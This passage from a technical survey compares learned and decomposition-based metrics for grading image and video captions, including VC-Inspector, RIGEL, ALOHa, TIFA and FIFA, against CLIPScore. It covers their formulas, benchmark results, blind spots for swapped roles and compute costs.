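For *VC-Inspector*, Roy Dipta and colleagues trained a video model to grade captions from 1 to 5 and to name the errors it finds. They started with human captions of ActivityNet videos and had a language model, Llama 3.3, list the objects and actions in each one. A program chose a random number of these, and Llama replaced each with something different but related, such as a truck for a car. If a caption has |O| objects and |A| actions and the program changes |R| of them, its grade comes from

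$$s=1-\frac{|R|}{|O|+|A|},\qquad \text{grade}=\operatorname{round}(4s+1)$$

"A woman hands a boy an umbrella" has three objects, counting the people, and one action. Replacing the umbrella with a guitar changes one of these four elements, which gives s = 0.75 and a grade of 4. Replacing all four gives a grade of 1. Roy Dipta and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts video, on 44,000 such captions. Unlike EMScore, the model receives the frames as a sequence, so the order of events could in principle affect the grade.

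| Metric | Agreement with ratings on VATEX-EVAL (τ × 100) | Accuracy on ActivityNet-FOIL |
|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 22.9 | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), without the extra training | 31.3 | Not reported |
| VC-Inspector (3B) | 38.0 | 99.3% |
| VC-Inspector (7B) | 42.6 | Not reported |

(EMScore's 22.9 is slightly below the figure from Shi and colleagues because some of the videos are no longer available.)

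The smaller VC-Inspector has higher agreement than EMScore, and more than half of that improvement comes from the base model. Training on false captions adds 6.7 points, and the written explanations seem to account for more than half of that gain. When the researchers trained the model on grades without the explanations, its agreement was 34.3.

The 99.3% should be read more cautiously because VC-Inspector was trained on ActivityNet captions with objects and actions replaced, and ActivityNet-FOIL replaces visual concepts in captions from the same dataset. VC-Inspector also gets 99.6% on FOIL's images, so the skill carries over to other pictures, but that test replaces nouns as well.

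Neither result concerns swapped roles. "A boy hands a woman an umbrella" contains the same objects and action as the true caption, so |R| is zero and the formula would give it a 5. The training data includes no low-graded examples of this error. Roy Dipta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly model attributes, spatial relations or the order of events.

*RIGEL* (2026) offers better evidence about real mistakes. Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues took a small version of Qwen3-VL and replaced its final layer, which chooses among all the words in its vocabulary, with one that chooses among five grades. They then trained the model on human ratings of image and video captions. On the ActivityNet captions in which Liu and Wan's annotators marked errors, RIGEL's grades have a correlation of 0.636 with the human ratings of factual accuracy, compared with 0.462 for FactVC and 0.253 for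 EMScore.

Those captions came from models built in 2023 or earlier. Recent captioners make subtler errors, and in the October 2026 study by Khedia and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly better than chance at separating accepted from rejected captions. RIGEL has not been tested on those captions, so we don't know whether training on ratings would have helped.

### Checking a caption piece by piece

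All the metrics so far in this section grade the caption as a whole. Others break it into parts and check each one, which also shows the user where the error is. CHAIR, an early example, counts the objects in a caption that aren't in the image. It works only for COCO's fixed list of objects and their synonyms, as Sarto and colleagues note in their survey.

*ALOHa* (2024) removes that restriction by having a language model extract the objects from the caption. It pairs them with objects from an object detector and from reference captions so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The caption's score is the lowest similarity among its pairs. If the woman, the boy and the umbrella match perfectly and an invented dog gets 0.4, the caption scores 0.4, while the average of the four would be 0.85. Unlike with CLIPScore, naming more real objects can't make up for the invented one.

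ALOHa compares lists of objects, and swapping the objects' roles in a caption doesn't change the list. The true caption and the swapped one therefore get the same score if the language model extracts the same objects from both. A better object detector wouldn't remove this limit, which is as firm as EMScore's inability to detect the order of frames.

*TIFA* (2023) uses questions instead of objects to check whether a picture matches a text. It was designed for pictures generated from text, but the method can also check a caption against a picture. A language model turns the text into multiple-choice questions, another model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the text. For "parent pointing at child", one of the questions is "who is pointing at the child?", which tests whether the parent is the one pointing.

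Splitting a caption into separate questions often loses the connection between its parts. Lin and colleagues compared VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole caption, with three methods that split it, using CLIP-FlanT5 to answer the questions in every case. On Winoground, VQAScore had a Group Score of 46.0%, while TIFA had 16.0% and the other two had 14.0% and 9.8%. One Winoground caption describes someone who talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily. One of the three methods asked whether "the someone" was talking on the phone. The answer is yes for both pictures in that item, so it doesn't show which person is angry.

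*FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for video. Suppose a clip shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, but the caption describes one person wearing both. "One person wears red clothes" and "one person wears a blue hat" are each true of the clip, so checking them separately misses the error. FIFA therefore adds event-level facts, which combine an action with all the caption's details about the participants. A language model turns all the facts into yes-or-no questions, and a video model answers them.

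Some questions make sense only if the answer to another is "yes". There is no point in asking whether the dog is white if there is no dog. FIFA records these dependencies and gives question i the score

$$\hat s_i=\mathbb 1[a_i=\text{yes}]\prod_{j:\,i\text{ depends on }j}s_j$$

where a_i is the answer to question i, and s_j is 1 if the answer to question j is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all questions.

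For the role-swapped umbrella caption, there might be five questions: is there a boy, is there a woman, is there an umbrella, does someone hand over an umbrella, and does the boy hand it to the woman? The first four answers are "yes" and only the last is "no", so the caption scores 0.8.

To catch a role swap, at least one claim must name the action together with a participant in the wrong role. If a woman hands a boy an umbrella, "the boy hands over the umbrella" is enough, but "someone hands over the umbrella" isn't. If two boys are in the clip, the claim must also identify which one it means, such as "the boy in the red coat". If the boy later gives the umbrella back, the claim must also specify the time, because "the boy hands the woman the umbrella" is then true of part of the clip.

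The verifier also has to answer correctly. The best of the six video models that Jing and colleagues tested answered 80.1% of the questions about video captions correctly. If that rate held for true claims and the errors were independent, a true caption with five claims would pass every check only about a third of the time. Its average score would be 0.8, the same score that the role-swapped caption gets from a perfect verifier.

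FIFA's scores still correlated at 0.58 with human ratings of video captions, compared with 0.05 for CLIPScore, though the test had only 60 examples. FIFA checks only what a caption states, so "A woman hands over an umbrella" would get full marks even though it leaves out the boy.

*DEPICT* (2026), a metric for generated images, combines the two approaches by adding VQAScore's question about the whole text to a set of detailed questions.

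### Mistakes that judges share

A judge built from the same kind of model as the captioner may make the same mistakes. Koyama and colleagues give an example in which a caption misreads "crepes" on a sign as "cremes" and leaves out the background. People gave it 0.42 out of 1. RIGEL gave it 0.78, G-VEval and FLEUR both gave it 0.83, and the unmodified Qwen3-VL gave it 0.72. Averaging the four judges' scores would not have corrected the error, because all four were too high.

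Roy Dipta and colleagues had a captioner, Qwen2.5-VL, revise its captions using a judge's feedback. Its descriptions of events started with an F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, of 58.2. After up to ten rounds of feedback from an unmodified copy of the same model, the score fell to 18.8. With feedback from VC-Inspector it was 58.6, so the judge's training prevented the decline but hardly improved the captions.

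For video, the score also depends on which frames the judge model receives. G-VEval gives GPT-4o three frames, from the start, middle and end of the clip, joined into one labelled picture. If a woman hands someone an umbrella between two of those frames, the model has to infer who gave it to whom without a frame that shows it.

It is largely unknown how well the newest general models would judge captions. The most recent one in the comparison by Gomes and colleagues is GPT-4o, from 2024, and there appear to be no published results for late-2026 frontier models as caption judges on SugarCrepe or Winoground. GPT-4o's results are uneven. It gets 94.4% on VALSE's role swaps, many of which are absurd, but 78.4% on SugarCrepe's object swaps and only 61.3% when SugarCrepe replaces an object. The last figure is hard to reconcile with its 92.9% on nocaps-FOIL, though ties between the scores it gives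 captions may partly explain the difference. Current models may be able to do better than these figures.

### When a cosine is good enough

CLIPScore remains far cheaper than any of these alternatives. Gomes and colleagues estimate the computation needed to score one caption, in billions of operations:

| Metric | Billions of operations per caption | Compared with CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | 7.3 | 1 |
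| BEiTScore-B | 84 | 12 times |
| BEiTScore-L | 297 | 41 times |
| VQAScore | 3,742 | 514 times |
| FLEUR and EXPERT | 9,317 | 1,280 times |

On a data-centre graphics card, EXPERT takes 0.36 seconds to score a caption, or 3.8 seconds if it also writes an explanation. Scoring the 17,000 captions from the 2015 COCO challenge, which CLIPScore could handle in minutes, would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, or 18 hours with explanations. A team that tests a new captioner once a week can easily spare an hour and 40 minutes to catch more errors.

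Filtering web data with GPT-4o would be expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $56.10 to have it score 47,830 captions, and at that price, scoring LAION's 50 billion pairs would have cost nearly $60 million. In most of the pairs that such a filter removes, the image and text are unrelated, and CLIP is good at recognizing those.

VC-Inspector seems to be an exception, since it took 0.30 seconds per clip in its creators' test, while EMScore took 0.42. But its creators ran it with software designed for speed and ran EMScore with its original code. They also acknowledge that VC-Inspector needs more computation than a metric based only on embeddings.

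Dual encoders are also faster for search. To compare 1,000 pictures with 1,000 captions, CLIP encodes each item once, for a total of 2,000 runs, and computing the million cosines then takes almost no time. A cross-encoder has to process every pair, which would take 100 hours at EXPERT's speed.

A metric that is better at detecting swaps does not always agree better with people. On Flickr8K-Expert, where many of the bad captions belong to other photographs, τ is 41.0 for VQAScore and 52.3 for CLIPScore. If the task is to find captions on the wrong topic, VQAScore could give worse results than CLIPScore while using 500 times as much compute.

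Cosine similarity is therefore a reasonable choice for searching a collection, discarding unrelated pairs, and making a quick first comparison of drafts that name different things. It is a poor choice for deciding whether a particular caption is true or for choosing between drafts that differ in who did what. Where both speed and accuracy matter, CLIPScore can discard the worst matches and a cross-encoder can check the rest. The CLIPScore cut-off should be low, because a true caption discarded at that stage never reaches the cross-encoder.
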